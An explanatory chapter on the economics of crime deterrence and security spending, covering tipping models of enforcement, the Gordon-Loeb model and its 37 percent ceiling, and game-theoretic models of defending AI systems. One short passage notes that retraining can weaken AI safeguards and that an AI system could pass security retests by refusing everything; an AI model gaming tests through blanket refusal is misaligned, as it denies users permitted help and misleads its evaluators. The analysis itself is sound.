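In the worked examples, the government chooses the probability of punishment directly. In practice, it often chooses how many police officers, courtrooms and prison cells to pay for, and the probability then depends on how many people offend. When offenses increase, the same capacity is spread over more cases, so each offender is less likely to be punished, which encourages more offenses. When offenses fall, each offender is more likely to be punished, which discourages further offenses.

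The policy researchers Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer studied this process in a 2009 paper, *The Dynamics of Deterrence*. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), Kleiman explained it using the example of a classroom. A teacher can deal with one unruly child at once, but not with twenty, and when there are twenty the children learn that they can get away with almost anything. The same children with the same teacher may behave well or badly depending on chance events at the start of the class.

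In a hypothetical town of 100 people, for example, each person gains 30 from an offense, the fine is 100, and the police can punish 10 offenses a year. People use what happened the year before to estimate their chance of being caught.

- If all 100 offend, the chance of punishment is 10 percent and the expected fine is 10, so everyone offends again.
- If fewer than 10 offend, punishment is certain and the expected fine is 100, so they stop.
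- The tipping point is between 33 and 34 offenders, where the expected fine falls below 30.

The town can therefore settle at 100 offenses a year or at none, with the same police and the same people. With 100 offenses it punishes 10 people a year, and with none it punishes nobody. If everyone is offending, the town can pay for 40 punishments for one year. The expected fine rises to 40, everyone stops, and offenses stay at zero after the police return to their old capacity. Kleiman reports that he and Kilmer proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that more capacity can reduce punishments as well as violations and that a temporary increase can have a lasting effect.

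The town might not need the temporary increase. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), concentrating punishment on some offenders can require less punishment than spreading it evenly. The police could announce that they will always deal first with offenders from one group of 25 people. Members of that group then face at least a 40 percent chance of punishment and stop offending. Because the first group no longer takes up their time, the police can extend the warning to a second group of 25, and so on through the town.

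The town would miss this opportunity if it relied on the marginal conditions, which compare only small changes in spending. When all 100 people offend, paying for an eleventh punishment raises the expected fine from 10 to 11 and deters nobody, so it looks like a waste. The town would have to consider a large change to find out that having no offenses is cheaper.

It could also be misled into cutting too much. Once nobody offends, reducing capacity from 10 punishments to 3 appears to do no harm. But then only 11 people, rather than 34, would have to offend in the same year to tip the town back. Stigler's figures on counterfeiting illustrate the difficulty. In 1967 the American public lost about $1.7 million to counterfeit money, while the Secret Service spent perhaps $8.5 million suppressing it. Stigler thought the agency should ask whether another dollar of spending would reduce counterfeiting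 by a dollar. That is the right question if losses respond smoothly to spending, but if counterfeiting has a tipping point, some capacity that looks idle may be keeping it rare.

American crime figures are at least consistent with overstretched enforcement. Ehrlich (1996), in *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses*, reports that seven serious crimes known to the police rose from 1,887 per 100,000 people in 1960 to 5,897 in 1991, while the number of people entering state prison, as a share of those crimes, fell from 2.8 to 0.8 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 53 prison admissions per 100,000 people in 1960 and 47 in 1991, so admissions fell slightly while reported crime roughly tripled. The figures can't show whether weaker punishment caused the rise in crime or resulted from it. Ehrlich also cautions that victim surveys show different trends for some of these crimes.

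Tipping models work only if most people can be deterred. If 34 people in the town would offend no matter the fine, the expected fine could never stay above 30, and everyone else would eventually offend too. With only 15 such people, the other 85 would obey and low crime would be cheap to maintain, but the town would still have 15 offenses every year.

### Rights and police budgets

Many people believe that a person's right not to be assaulted should not depend on the cost of policing. *The Theory of Value Dilemma* points out that the economic approach assumes a consequentialist theory of value, which judges policies by their results. Nobody can say whether deterring an offense is worth the cost without a measure of how bad the offense is, and someone who thinks that rights have no price will refuse to supply one.

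The usual reply is that anyone with a finite budget already accepts some offenses in exchange for lower spending on prevention. Stigler noted that with enough police officers, the state could identify almost every speeding car. He took the successful hunts for Britain's Great Train robbers and for the killer of Martin Luther King Jr. as evidence that few sane criminals could escape a determined enough search. No country searches that hard for every burglar. Even a government that never calculates an optimal number of burglaries chooses a police budget, and a larger budget would prevent some of the burglaries that occur.

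More enforcement can also violate rights. Friedman mentions that courts may convict more innocent people and that officials may misuse the powers they acquire to catch criminals. So even someone who cares only about protecting rights has a reason not to maximize enforcement.

But the reply does not show that total cost should decide how much to spend or whom to protect. Friedman measures a loss by what the person would pay to avoid it, which gives more weight to people with more money. He also notes that the simple economic theory seems to call for a heavier penalty when a murder victim is more valuable. Someone can accept that police budgets are limited and still insist that the police protect rich and poor equally, or that they put preventing assaults before preventing more expensive thefts. Such a policy would probably still leave some crime, but it might leave fewer or different crimes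 than the policy with the lowest total cost.

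## The Gordon-Loeb model of security spending

A firm usually can't punish the people who attack its computers, so it can only spend money to make attacks fail. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend, and later writers on security budgets have mostly started from their model.

### What the firm knows and what it chooses

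The firm owns some information worth protecting, such as a customer list, a strategic plan or a website. Gordon and Loeb describe its position with four quantities:

- t is the probability that someone attacks;
- λ is the loss if the attack succeeds;
- v is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm buys no further protection;
- z is the amount the firm spends on further protection.

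Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm can change v but not t, since a firm usually has more control over its defenses than over who attacks them. They combine t and λ into the potential loss, L = tλ. If a breach would cost $1 million and the chance of an attack is 40 percent, L is $400,000. If half of attacks would succeed, the expected loss vL is $200,000.

The model covers one period and one threat. The firm is risk neutral, which Gordon and Loeb thought reasonable for most security decisions, though they excluded catastrophic losses.

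The breach probability function S(z, v) is the probability that an attack succeeds after the firm has spent z. Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about it:

1. Information that is completely invulnerable stays that way, whatever the firm spends.
2. If the firm spends nothing more, the probability that an attack succeeds is v.
3. Each additional dollar reduces the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. With enough money the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes, but no finite amount makes vulnerable information perfectly secure.

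Gordon (2024), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, defends the last point by arguing that complete security is technically and economically unrealistic. That is probably true of most systems in use. But the model assumes some risk of a breach will remain, whereas the warehouse owner could eliminate the risk of a break-in by closing the warehouse. Gordon and Loeb mention a similar option for computers, burying the machine in concrete thirty feet underground where nobody can attack or use it, but their model doesn't include that choice. A firm deciding whether to delete an old customer list would have to compare the cost of deleting it with the lowest total cost of keeping it.

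The vulnerability v already reflects the firm's existing protection. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) stress in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* that z is spending on top of that. This makes it more plausible that even a few dollars will help, because a firm with computer staff can ask them to work another hour on security. A firm with no defenses might have to buy a whole system before it got any benefit.

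### When to stop spending

Spending z reduces the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L. The firm's net benefit is the reduction minus the cost:

[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Because vL is fixed, the firm maximizes this by minimizing S(z, v)L + z, as Loeb (2014) points out in *Economic Aspects of Cybersecurity*. The warehouse owner minimized the same total cost.

If S_z is the change in the breach probability from one more dollar of spending, that dollar saves −S_z L. The minus sign makes the saving positive, since S_z is negative. The warehouse owner's rule, that the last dollar should save exactly one dollar, then gives the best level of spending, z*:

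−S_z(z*, v)L = 1

If the first dollar spent on extra security reduces the expected loss by a dollar or less, the firm should buy no further protection. A larger potential loss increases the saving from each dollar, so the firm should spend as much or more to protect more valuable information.

### Two formulas for the breach probability

To calculate actual amounts, Gordon and Loeb chose two formulas for S that satisfy the three assumptions, and called them class I and class II.

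Class I is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how effective security spending is. Gordon and Loeb require α to be positive and β to be at least 1. If β is 1, spending 1/α dollars halves the breach probability and spending 2/α dollars cuts it to a third. The next dollar saves αβvL/(αz + 1)^(β+1). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for z gives

z* = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

Class II is S = v^(αz+1). Here, every 1/α dollars of spending multiplies the breach probability by v. The next dollar saves −αL(ln v)v^(αz+1), where ln is the natural logarithm. This is positive because ln v is negative when v is between 0 and 1. Setting it equal to 1 gives

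z* = ln(−αvL ln v)/(−α ln v)

If either formula produces a negative number, the best amount to spend is zero.

Gordon and Loeb give an example using class I, with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000. Suppose every attack would succeed without more protection, so v = 1. Then αβvL is 4, its square root is 2, and the best spending is (2 − 1)/0.00001, or $100,000, which is 25 percent of the expected loss. This spending halves the probability that an attack succeeds and leaves an expected loss of $200,000. The total cost is $300,000, compared with $400,000 if the firm did nothing. If L represents a 40 percent chance of an attack that would cost $1 million, the overall chance of a breach falls from 40 to 20 percent.

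If v is 0.5 instead, αβvL is 2 and the best spending is $41,421, or 20.7 percent of the $200,000 expected loss. About 35 percent of attacks still succeed at that spending, and the expected loss falls to $141,421. Halving the vulnerability reduces the best spending by more than half.

The table extends the example to other vulnerabilities and adds class II with the same α and L. The two classes are easiest to compare at v = 0.5, where $100,000 of protection would halve the breach probability under both formulas.

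| Vulnerability | Expected loss with no further spending | Class I: first dollar saves | Class I: best spending | Class II: first dollar saves | Class II: best spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $40,000 | $0.40 | $0 | $0.92 | $0 |
| 0.3 | $120,000 | $1.20 | $9,545 | $1.44 | $30,561 |
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $2.00 | $41,421 | $1.39 | $47,123 |
| 0.6 | $240,000 | $2.40 | $54,919 | $1.23 | $39,885 |
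| 0.75 | $300,000 | $3.00 | $73,205 | $0.86 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $360,000 | $3.60 | $89,737 | $0.38 | $0 |
| 1 | $400,000 | $4.00 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |

These amounts are for protection that the firm uses up within the period. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) extends class I to software, equipment and training that last for years. If protection loses a fraction δ of its value each year and the firm could earn a return r on its money elsewhere, a dollar's worth of protection costs only r + δ dollars a year.

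Suppose the firm in the example has v = 1 and faces the same potential loss every year, with r at 5 percent and δ at 20 percent. It should keep adding protection until another dollar's worth saves only 25 cents a year. It would then have $300,000 of protection instead of $100,000, and a quarter of attacks would succeed instead of half. Each year, the firm would spend $60,000 replacing what wears out and give up $15,000 in returns it could have earned elsewhere. A firm that compares the full price of long-lasting equipment with only one year's reduction in losses will buy too little of it.

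### Why the most vulnerable information may get no protection

Under class II, the firm in the table should spend on security only when its vulnerability is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range, there is little expected loss to prevent. At a vulnerability of 0.1, $100,000 of protection would stop nine-tenths of the attacks that now succeed, but the entire expected loss is only $40,000.

Above that range, security spending has little effect. At a vulnerability of 0.9, $100,000 reduces the breach probability only from 90 to 81 percent, which saves $36,000. The spending works like a second barrier identical to the firm's existing one, which attackers get past nine times out of ten. At a vulnerability of 1, adding more such barriers does nothing. Under class I, the same $100,000 would cut the breach probability from 90 to 45 percent and save $180,000.

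Gordon and Loeb's example of such information is a firm's plan to sell a business unit. So many employees and outside contacts may know about the plan that even mild secrecy would cost too much. They suggest that managers in a class II situation should normally concentrate on moderately vulnerable information. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Gordon-Loeb Model for Investing in Information Security* (2007) gives this advice more generally, saying that protecting moderately vulnerable information may offer a higher return.

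Gordon and Loeb proved only that their three assumptions do not guarantee that the best spending rises with vulnerability. Class II is a case where it doesn't. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that the best spending never falls as vulnerability rises if each dollar reduces the breach probability at least as much for more vulnerable information as for less vulnerable information. Class I meets this condition. So would an unlocked server room, which is extremely vulnerable but needs only a cheap lock. A secret that hundreds of people already know is closer to class II.

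Optimal spending can also fall as vulnerability rises for the opposite reason, that protection works so well that the firm needs less of it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using the model, gives the example of a manufacturer that buys protection in units of $1 million, which is more effective where vulnerability is high. For a database worth $100 million, spending z million dollars divides the breach probability by (1 + z)² if the vulnerability is 0.6 and by (1 + z)³ if it is 0.8. The firm should spend $4 million on the less vulnerable database, which leaves an expected loss of $2.4 million. It should spend only $3 million on the more vulnerable one, which leaves a smaller expected loss of $1.25 million.

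Protection may also discourage attacks. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, describe an extension of class II in which spending reduces the threat probability t as well as the vulnerability. If the deterrent effect is strong enough, the firm should spend heavily to protect even highly vulnerable information, because deterring an attack prevents the loss even when the attack would certainly have succeeded.

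A firm therefore needs to know how well protection works on its most vulnerable systems before it decides to leave them unprotected. At a vulnerability of 0.9, the choice of formula changes the best spending in the table from about $90,000 to nothing. There is little evidence about which formula is right. *Empirical-Analysis Methodology for Information-Security Investment* (Liu, Tanaka and Matsuura, 2008) used a survey of Japanese firms to test how the effects of security spending vary with vulnerability to computer viruses, and found only weak support for the model.

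### Why spending stays below 37 percent of the expected loss

Protection can't save more than the expected loss, vL, so the firm should never spend more than that. Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both of their formulas, the best spending is never more than 1/e (about 37 percent) of the expected loss, where e is the base of natural logarithms.

The proof for class II is short. Let x = −αvL ln v, which is the amount the first dollar saves. Dividing the formula for the best spending by vL gives

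z*/(vL) = (ln x)/x

The slope of the right side is (1 − ln x)/x², which is positive when x is less than e and negative when x is greater. So whatever the values of α, v and L, the right side is at most 1/e, which it reaches at x = e.

The firm should spend the largest share of the expected loss on protection when the first dollar spent saves about $2.72. The share is low when the first dollar saves barely more than a dollar, because protection is then hardly worth buying. It is also low when the first dollar saves $100, because the firm then gets nearly all the benefit by spending less than 5 percent of the expected loss.

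With α still at 0.00001, this happens if the vulnerability is about 0.37 and the potential loss is about $739,000. The expected loss before any new spending is about $272,000. The best amount to spend is $100,000, which reduces the expected loss to $100,000.

For class I, the largest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β+1). It is 25 percent when β is 1, about 30 percent when β is 2 and 35 percent when β is 10. As β increases further, it approaches 37 percent without reaching it. In the example with β = 1, the firm with a vulnerability of 1 already spends 25 percent, the largest share it should.

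Lelarge found that the limit holds more generally, whenever each additional dollar reduces the remaining breach probability by the same percentage as the previous dollar or by a smaller one. Functions with this property are called log-convex, and they include both of Gordon and Loeb's formulas.

To see why this is enough, suppose the firm spends z* and the remaining expected loss is R. The last dollar saved one dollar, so it reduced the expected loss by a proportion of about 1/R. Every earlier dollar reduced it by at least that proportion. The original expected loss must therefore have been at least Re^(z*/R), which means that

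z*/(vL) ≤ (z*/R)e^(−z*/R)

The right side is at most 1/e, and it equals 1/e only when z* = R. The firm can therefore reach the limit only if its spending on protection equals the loss it still expects, as in the $100,000 example.

Log-convexity is a stronger requirement than diminishing returns, and later writers found functions that meet Gordon and Loeb's three assumptions but for which the limit does not hold. Gordon and Loeb showed that the limit still holds if some of the risk remains no matter how much is spent.

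### Misreadings of the 37 percent limit

Many people mistake the limit for a recommendation. Maréchal, Mermoud and colleagues (2024) write in *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* that Gordon and Loeb found an "optimal investment level" of 37 percent of the expected loss. The Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Gordon and Loeb taught, makes this mistake easier in *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), which announces their latest paper, an application of the model to attacks that use AI. The announcement correctly describes 37 percent as a general maximum but also calls it a "benchmark" for budgets.

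How much a firm loses by aiming for 37 percent depends on its class and vulnerability. In the class I example with a vulnerability of 1, it would spend about $147,000 instead of the optimal $100,000. Its total cost would rise only from $300,000 to about $309,000, because the extra spending also reduces its expected loss. But under class II with a vulnerability of 0.9, it would spend about $132,000 to reduce its expected loss by $47,000, when the optimum is to spend nothing.

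People can also mistakenly apply the percentage to the potential loss instead of the expected loss. If a breach would cost $1 million, the chance of an attack is 40 percent, and half of attacks would succeed, the expected loss is $200,000 and the limit is 37 percent of that, or about $74,000. Gordon and Loeb warn that security vendors tend to emphasize the potential loss, which is typically about ten times the expected loss.

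*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the limit to controls on AI agents, programs that take actions on a firm's behalf. It recommends spending no more than a third of the expected harm on human review, automatic shutoffs and records of what the agents did, and calls anything above that "over-insuring." It correctly treats the figure as a maximum, but a third is slightly less than 37 percent, so the rule would exclude some spending that could be justified under the model. A firm building these controls from scratch would also have to pay fixed costs, such as the price of a record-keeping system, before it got any protection. Gordon and Loeb assumed no such costs and noted that fixed costs would raise the share of the expected loss that a firm could justify spending.

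The limit also does not directly determine how many breaches a firm should accept. The firm in the table spends nothing under class II with a vulnerability of 0.9, and 90 percent of attacks succeed. Suppose another firm has the same potential loss and a vulnerability of 0.5, but can buy protection that is a hundred times as effective per dollar (α = 0.001). Its optimal spending is $7,115, or 3.6 percent of its expected loss, and fewer than 4 attacks in 1,000 succeed.

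## Exceptions to the 37 percent ceiling and attackers who respond

The 37 percent ceiling on security spending holds for many breach probability functions besides Gordon and Loeb's two, but not for every function that meets their assumptions. *Investing in Cybersecurity* credits this extension to the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*. Lelarge's condition for the ceiling is that the function is log-convex, meaning that each dollar reduces the remaining breach probability by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it.

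### Which kinds of protection obey the ceiling

Independent protections meet Lelarge's condition. If a spam filter stops half of all attacks and a login check stops half of the rest, a quarter get through. A firm that buys the best-value protections first gets its largest percentage reductions per dollar first, so the ceiling applies, at least if the firm can buy part of a protection.

When protections depend on one another, it can be worth spending more than 37 percent of the expected loss. If burglars try both doors of a building, locking only one achieves nothing. Suppose the expected loss is $100,000, each lock costs $40,000, and two locks keep every burglar out. The owner should buy both, spending 80 percent of the expected loss.

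Fixed costs have a similar effect. In the class I example with a vulnerability of 1, the firm spent $100,000 to reduce its total cost from $400,000 to $300,000. If it first had to pay $90,000 for a security system, it would still save $10,000 overall, and its spending would rise to $190,000, or 47.5 percent of the expected loss. If the system cost more than $100,000, the firm should spend nothing.

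The ceiling can fail even without fixed costs or interdependent protections. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, used the function

S = v(1 − z/b)^k

for spending z up to b, the price of complete protection. Suppose k is 2, and both b and the expected loss are $200,000. Spending $100,000 reduces the expected loss to $50,000, for a total cost of $150,000, which is the lowest possible. The firm therefore spends 50 percent of its expected loss. Complete protection would cost $200,000, no better than doing nothing.

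This function is not log-convex. The first $1,000 reduces the breach probability by about 1 percent, but after $100,000 of spending, the next $1,000 reduces the remaining probability by about 2 percent. Gordon and Loeb ruled out complete protection, so Willemson also described a curve that follows the formula until just past the best amount and then flattens, approaching zero without reaching it. The best amount stays the same, so the ceiling fails under the original assumptions too.

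The most a firm should spend under Willemson's formula is ((k − 1)/k)^(k−1) of the expected loss. This share is 50 percent when k is 2 and 79 percent when k is 1.1, and it approaches 100 percent as k approaches 1. Willemson kept k above 2 to meet a technical requirement that the function's second derivative be continuous, and got shares above 50 percent by dropping that requirement. Dropping it isn't necessary, because the second derivative is discontinuous only at b, and the flattened curve departs from the formula before reaching b.

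A firm gains little from security spending when the best amount to spend is nearly as large as its expected loss. With k at 1.1 and an expected loss of $200,000, it would spend up to $157,000, still expect to lose $14,000, and end up about $28,000 better off.

Willemson credits the earliest exceptions to Kjell Hausken, who departed further from the original model. In one of Hausken's cases, the breach probability follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last dollars reduce it less than those in between. The firm should then spend nothing until vulnerability passes a certain level, and a substantial amount once it does. With constant or increasing returns, the firm should buy either complete protection or none. If every dollar reduces the expected loss by $1.10 until protection is complete, the firm should buy complete protection, which costs 91 percent of the expected loss.

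Willemson saw no reason to assume that real threats follow either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas. The ceiling is a reasonable guess for a collection of independent measures, but it isn't a good reason to reject a project that needs a large initial investment.

### Harm to outsiders

When a firm loses its customers' data, the customers also suffer. Gordon and co-authors later added this to the model, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes. They split the loss from a breach into the firm's own loss, L_P, and the loss to other people and organizations, L_E. Replacing the firm's loss with the total gives a ceiling on the socially best spending, z_SC:

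z_SC ≤ v(L_P + L_E)/e

For example, the class I firm with a vulnerability of 0.5 and a potential loss of $400,000 would spend $41,421. If a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, the best amount for the firm and outsiders combined is $100,000. On balance, the extra spending saves them about $24,000 together but costs the firm about $17,000, so the firm has no reason to spend it. If outsiders lose four times as much as the firm, the best amount is about $216,000, more than the firm's entire expected loss of $200,000.

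Infections that spread between computers create the same problem. In Lelarge's network model, firms that decide for themselves never reach the socially best level of security, because each ignores the protection it gives the others. Firms may also fail to coordinate. If protection is more useful when others have it too, they may all go without it even though they would all be better off protected.

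### Attacks that come in clusters

The original model has a fixed chance of attack in a single period. Real attacks often come in bursts, for example after criminals learn of a new flaw. Callegaro and colleagues represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each attack makes another more likely for a while. In their main example, attacks arrive at a rate of 27 a year in quiet times. Each attack raises that rate by 9, and half of the increase fades in about 17 days, so the firm faces about 60 attacks a year. Without new protection, 65 percent of them succeed at an average cost of $10,000 each, and the expected loss is about $395,000.

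Protection follows the class I formula and loses value at a rate of 20 percent a year. The firm can change its spending at any time, but rapid spending costs extra. The best policy is to spend more after an attack and less as the danger fades. For a firm that starts with no added protection, this policy reduces the year's expected loss to about $142,000.

| Policy compared with the adaptive one | Extra net benefit from the adaptive policy |
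|---|---|
| Best constant rate of spending | 2.6% to 15% |
| Plan that assumes 27 attacks a year | 7.6% to 11.4% |
| Plan with the right average that ignores clusters | 0.04% to 0.6% |

The adaptive policy's advantage over constant spending is largest for firms that start with little protection. The figures for the two plans apply to firms that start with no protection.

Both plans spend more early in the year, when new protection has longer to pay off. A plan based on the right average does almost as well as one that reacts to every attack, so most of the 15 percent gain must come from spending earlier, not from responding to clusters. Callegaro and colleagues attribute the small difference between the plans partly to assuming that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that only its average losses matter. If a burst of breaches could bankrupt a firm, that firm would probably gain more by reacting.

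### Attackers who give up when attacks don't pay

In all of these models, the attacker ignores what the defender does. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) lets the attacker respond. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a choice and the other sees it before acting. Here the defender of an AI system first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and how much on repairing the system after a compromise. The attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw.

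Let m be the rate at which the defender finds the flaw and μ the rate at which it repairs a compromised system. The attacker pays c for each unit of search effort, which finds the flaw at rate r, and earns g for each unit of time the system stays compromised. A small amount of effort has a chance of about r/m per unit of beating the defender to the flaw, and a compromise lasts 1/μ on average. The attacker therefore gives up if gr/(mμ) is no more than c. Writing θ for gr/c, the condition is

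mμ ≥ θ

If mμ is lower than θ, the attacker searches, and the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ).

Let κ be the price of raising m by one unit, η the price of raising μ by one unit, and ℓ the defender's loss for each unit of time the system stays compromised. With existing rates m₀ and μ₀, the best policy is:

- **No added spending**, if m₀μ₀ ≥ θ already, or if κ ≥ ℓ/(2√(m₀μ₀θ)) and η ≥ (ℓ/μ₀²)(1 − ½√(m₀μ₀/θ)), so that neither kind of spending prevents more loss than it costs.
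- **Enough to make attack unprofitable**, if m₀μ₀ < θ and either κ ≤ ℓ/(2θ) or η ≤ ℓm₀²/(2θ²).
- **Partial protection**, in all other cases.

The table uses the values from Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, m₀ = μ₀ = 1, θ = 4 and ℓ = 8. They chose these for illustration and did not estimate them from real attacks.

| Price of discovery (κ) | Price of repair (η) | Best policy | Chance of compromise | Added spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
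|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | No added spending | 50% | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 2 | Partial protection | 33% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | Make attack unprofitable | 0% | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

In the last row the optimal number of attacks is zero. The defender reaches this corner solution at a finite cost, without making the system impenetrable. Just before the attacker gives up, another unit of discovery still prevents a loss of ℓ/(2θ), which is 1 in this example, and costs only 0.6, so the defender should keep buying discovery until attacks stop. In Willemson's example, by contrast, the last dollars before complete protection save almost nothing, so the firm stops halfway.

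Whether the optimal chance of compromise is zero depends on what attacks cost the attacker and what the attacker earns from them. If the attacker's cost of effort falls by three-quarters and the defender's prices stay the same, θ rises from 4 to 16, and the optimal chance of compromise rises from zero to 58 percent. Cheaper attack tools could therefore turn a system worth defending completely into one where the defender should tolerate many compromises. An attacker who wants to do damage for its own sake may also be much harder to deter than one who wants money.

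Repair is still valuable when compromises continue. A defender who could pay only for discovery would accept the same 58 percent chance of compromise, but would spend an average of 0.58 units of time compromised instead of 0.25, counting cases with no compromise as zero. When both kinds of spending are worthwhile, cheaper repair shortens compromises but does not make them less frequent.

### Fixing each flaw and fixing all of them

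Majumdar and Chavan also ask whether a defender who keeps finding and repairing flaws will ever finish. Suppose a system is open to N possible attacks, and each one still unfixed has at least a probability ε of discovery in every round of testing. If every repair works and later updates never undo it, the chance that any attack still works after t rounds is at most

N(1 − ε)^t

With 1,000 attacks and a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, the defender can be at least 99 percent sure after 225 rounds of having fixed them all. Repairs that block whole families of similar attacks can reduce the number of rounds needed.

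The result changes if new attacks keep becoming possible. A language model that accepts longer inputs, for example, may be open to attacks that would not fit into shorter ones. Suppose ten new attacks become possible every week, and the defender blocks each within a week. Each attack eventually stops working, but at any given time another still works, so the system is always vulnerable to an attacker who can use any of them.

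The assumption that repairs last is also hard to meet for AI systems, because further training can weaken safeguards from earlier training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest retesting every update against all known attacks, and including harmless requests so that a system can't pass by refusing everything. Some flaws are discovered only after an attacker has used them, so fixing them prevents a repeat but not the original harm.

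### Firms that deploy AI

A firm can also reduce its losses by using less of the technology that attackers exploit, as the warehouse owner could by closing the warehouse. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, n, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

(c + r)n − n²/2 − [n/(n + d)]scn − d

where c is the AI's capability, r is how well the firm is organized to use it, and s is the severity of breaches. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in, so the chance of a breach through the AI systems is n/(n + d). A breach costs scn, which rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable AI more access to data and more authority to act.

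For any given n, this is Gordon and Loeb's class I with β = 1, so the firm should never spend more than 25 percent of its expected loss on security. But it should also adjust n. If sc is above 1, the best deployment is

n = c + r + 1 − 2√(sc)

When s is above 1, the firm deploys less AI as the AI improves, until c reaches s. The table shows the best deployment for r = 2. Choi based the severities on the average breach cost in each industry, with the global average set to 1.

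| Capability | No breach risk | Retail (s = 0.71) | Health care (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.63 | 1.34 |

A firm may also rationally keep an older system. At a severity of 1.25, the figure Choi gives for financial services, upgrading from a capability of 0.5 to 2 lowers the firm's value from 1.76 to 1.69.

The numbers do not establish whether real hospitals should deploy less AI as it improves, because the units of capability and severity are arbitrary. The result also depends on the assumption that an AI system's access grows with its capability. Choi cites a survey in which 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that such surveys do not test this assumption. If a firm gives each system only the access its task requires, better AI need not make breaches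 worse, and the incentive to deploy less of it disappears.

Harm to outsiders lowers the best level of deployment further. If a breach at the financial firm costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, the firm chooses a deployment of 1.84 at a capability of 2, while the best level for society is 0.53. A regulator who can limit deployment but not set security spending should allow only 0.26, because the firm will spend too little on security. In Choi's health care example, where outsiders lose one and a half times as much as the firm, the best deployment for society is zero.

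*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) studies firms that use AI for defense while attackers also invest in AI. The attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning to evade its detection software. Suppose the chance of a breach is 20 percent without AI and the defender's AI reduces it to 6 percent. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of attacks, the chance rises to 11 percent. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the chance is 17 percent. A larger investment in defense gives attackers more to undermine, so some defensive spending can encourage them to invest more. Beyond a certain point, further defense discourages them.

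Bono finds that sharing information between points of entry can matter more than the size of the budget. A firm may have to protect email, laptops, cloud accounts and many other points of entry. If it spreads a fixed budget over more and more of them, protection at each one shrinks toward nothing. But if evidence of an attack at one point is just as useful for detecting attacks at all the others, the number of points no longer matters.

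Bono argues that firms will spend too much on their own defenses and too little on sharing information. The model has only one defender, however, and does not prove this. A firm's private defenses may send attackers to a less protected firm, while shared information helps everyone who receives it. Counting these effects on others would then raise the optimal spending on shared information and lower it for defenses that only divert attacks.

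## Evidence on whether actual spending is near the optimum

Even if the best level of crime is above zero, the present level may be too high or too low. A city can have burglaries whether it employs too few police or too many, so burglaries alone don't show whether it spends the right amount. That depends on the return on the last dollar spent, which is hard to measure. One reason is that cities hire officers when crime is rising, which can make police look ineffective.

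### The return on another police officer

*Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2018) estimates the return on police spending in 242 American cities, using data from 1960 to 2010. It compares each year's change in crime with the previous year's change in the number of officers.

They found that the standard police figures were full of errors. According to the FBI's records, New York had 37,240 officers in 2002, 28,614 in 2003 and 35,513 in 2004, but the department's own documents put the 2003 figure at 36,700. Such errors hardly matter when comparing a large city with a small one, but they can be larger than the real changes from one year to the next. Crime doesn't respond to changes in police numbers that exist only in the records, so a study that relies on those records will underestimate how much police reduce crime.

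The Census Bureau and the FBI count police officers separately, and their errors should be unrelated, so a change that appears in both counts is probably real. Chalfin and McCrary used each count to correct the other and concluded that earlier studies of this type had underestimated the effect of police by a factor of four or five. McCrary wrote in *Are Big Cities More Dangerous?* (2019) that the counting errors had "hopelessly compromised" those studies.

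| Crime | Reduction from 1 percent more police | Yearly cost of the crime per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 0.67% | $693 |
| Robbery | 0.56% | $36 |
| All violent crime | 0.34% | $936 |
| Burglary | 0.23% | $21 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 0.34% | $26 |
| All property crime | 0.17% | $59 |

Police cost these cities $341 per resident in 2010, and the seven crimes in the study cost $995 per resident. A 1 percent increase in police therefore had to reduce the cost of crime by 0.34 percent to pay for itself. Property crime costs too little for reducing it to justify the increase alone, so whether more police were worth the money depends mostly on how much they reduced murder.

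Chalfin and McCrary estimated that the cost of crime would fall by 0.47 percent if a city hired 1 percent more police. That is a return of about $1.37 per dollar spent on police, using the averages above. Their own figure is $1.63, or $1.31 after adding the cost of imprisoning people whom the extra officers arrest. They concluded that American cities had too few police.

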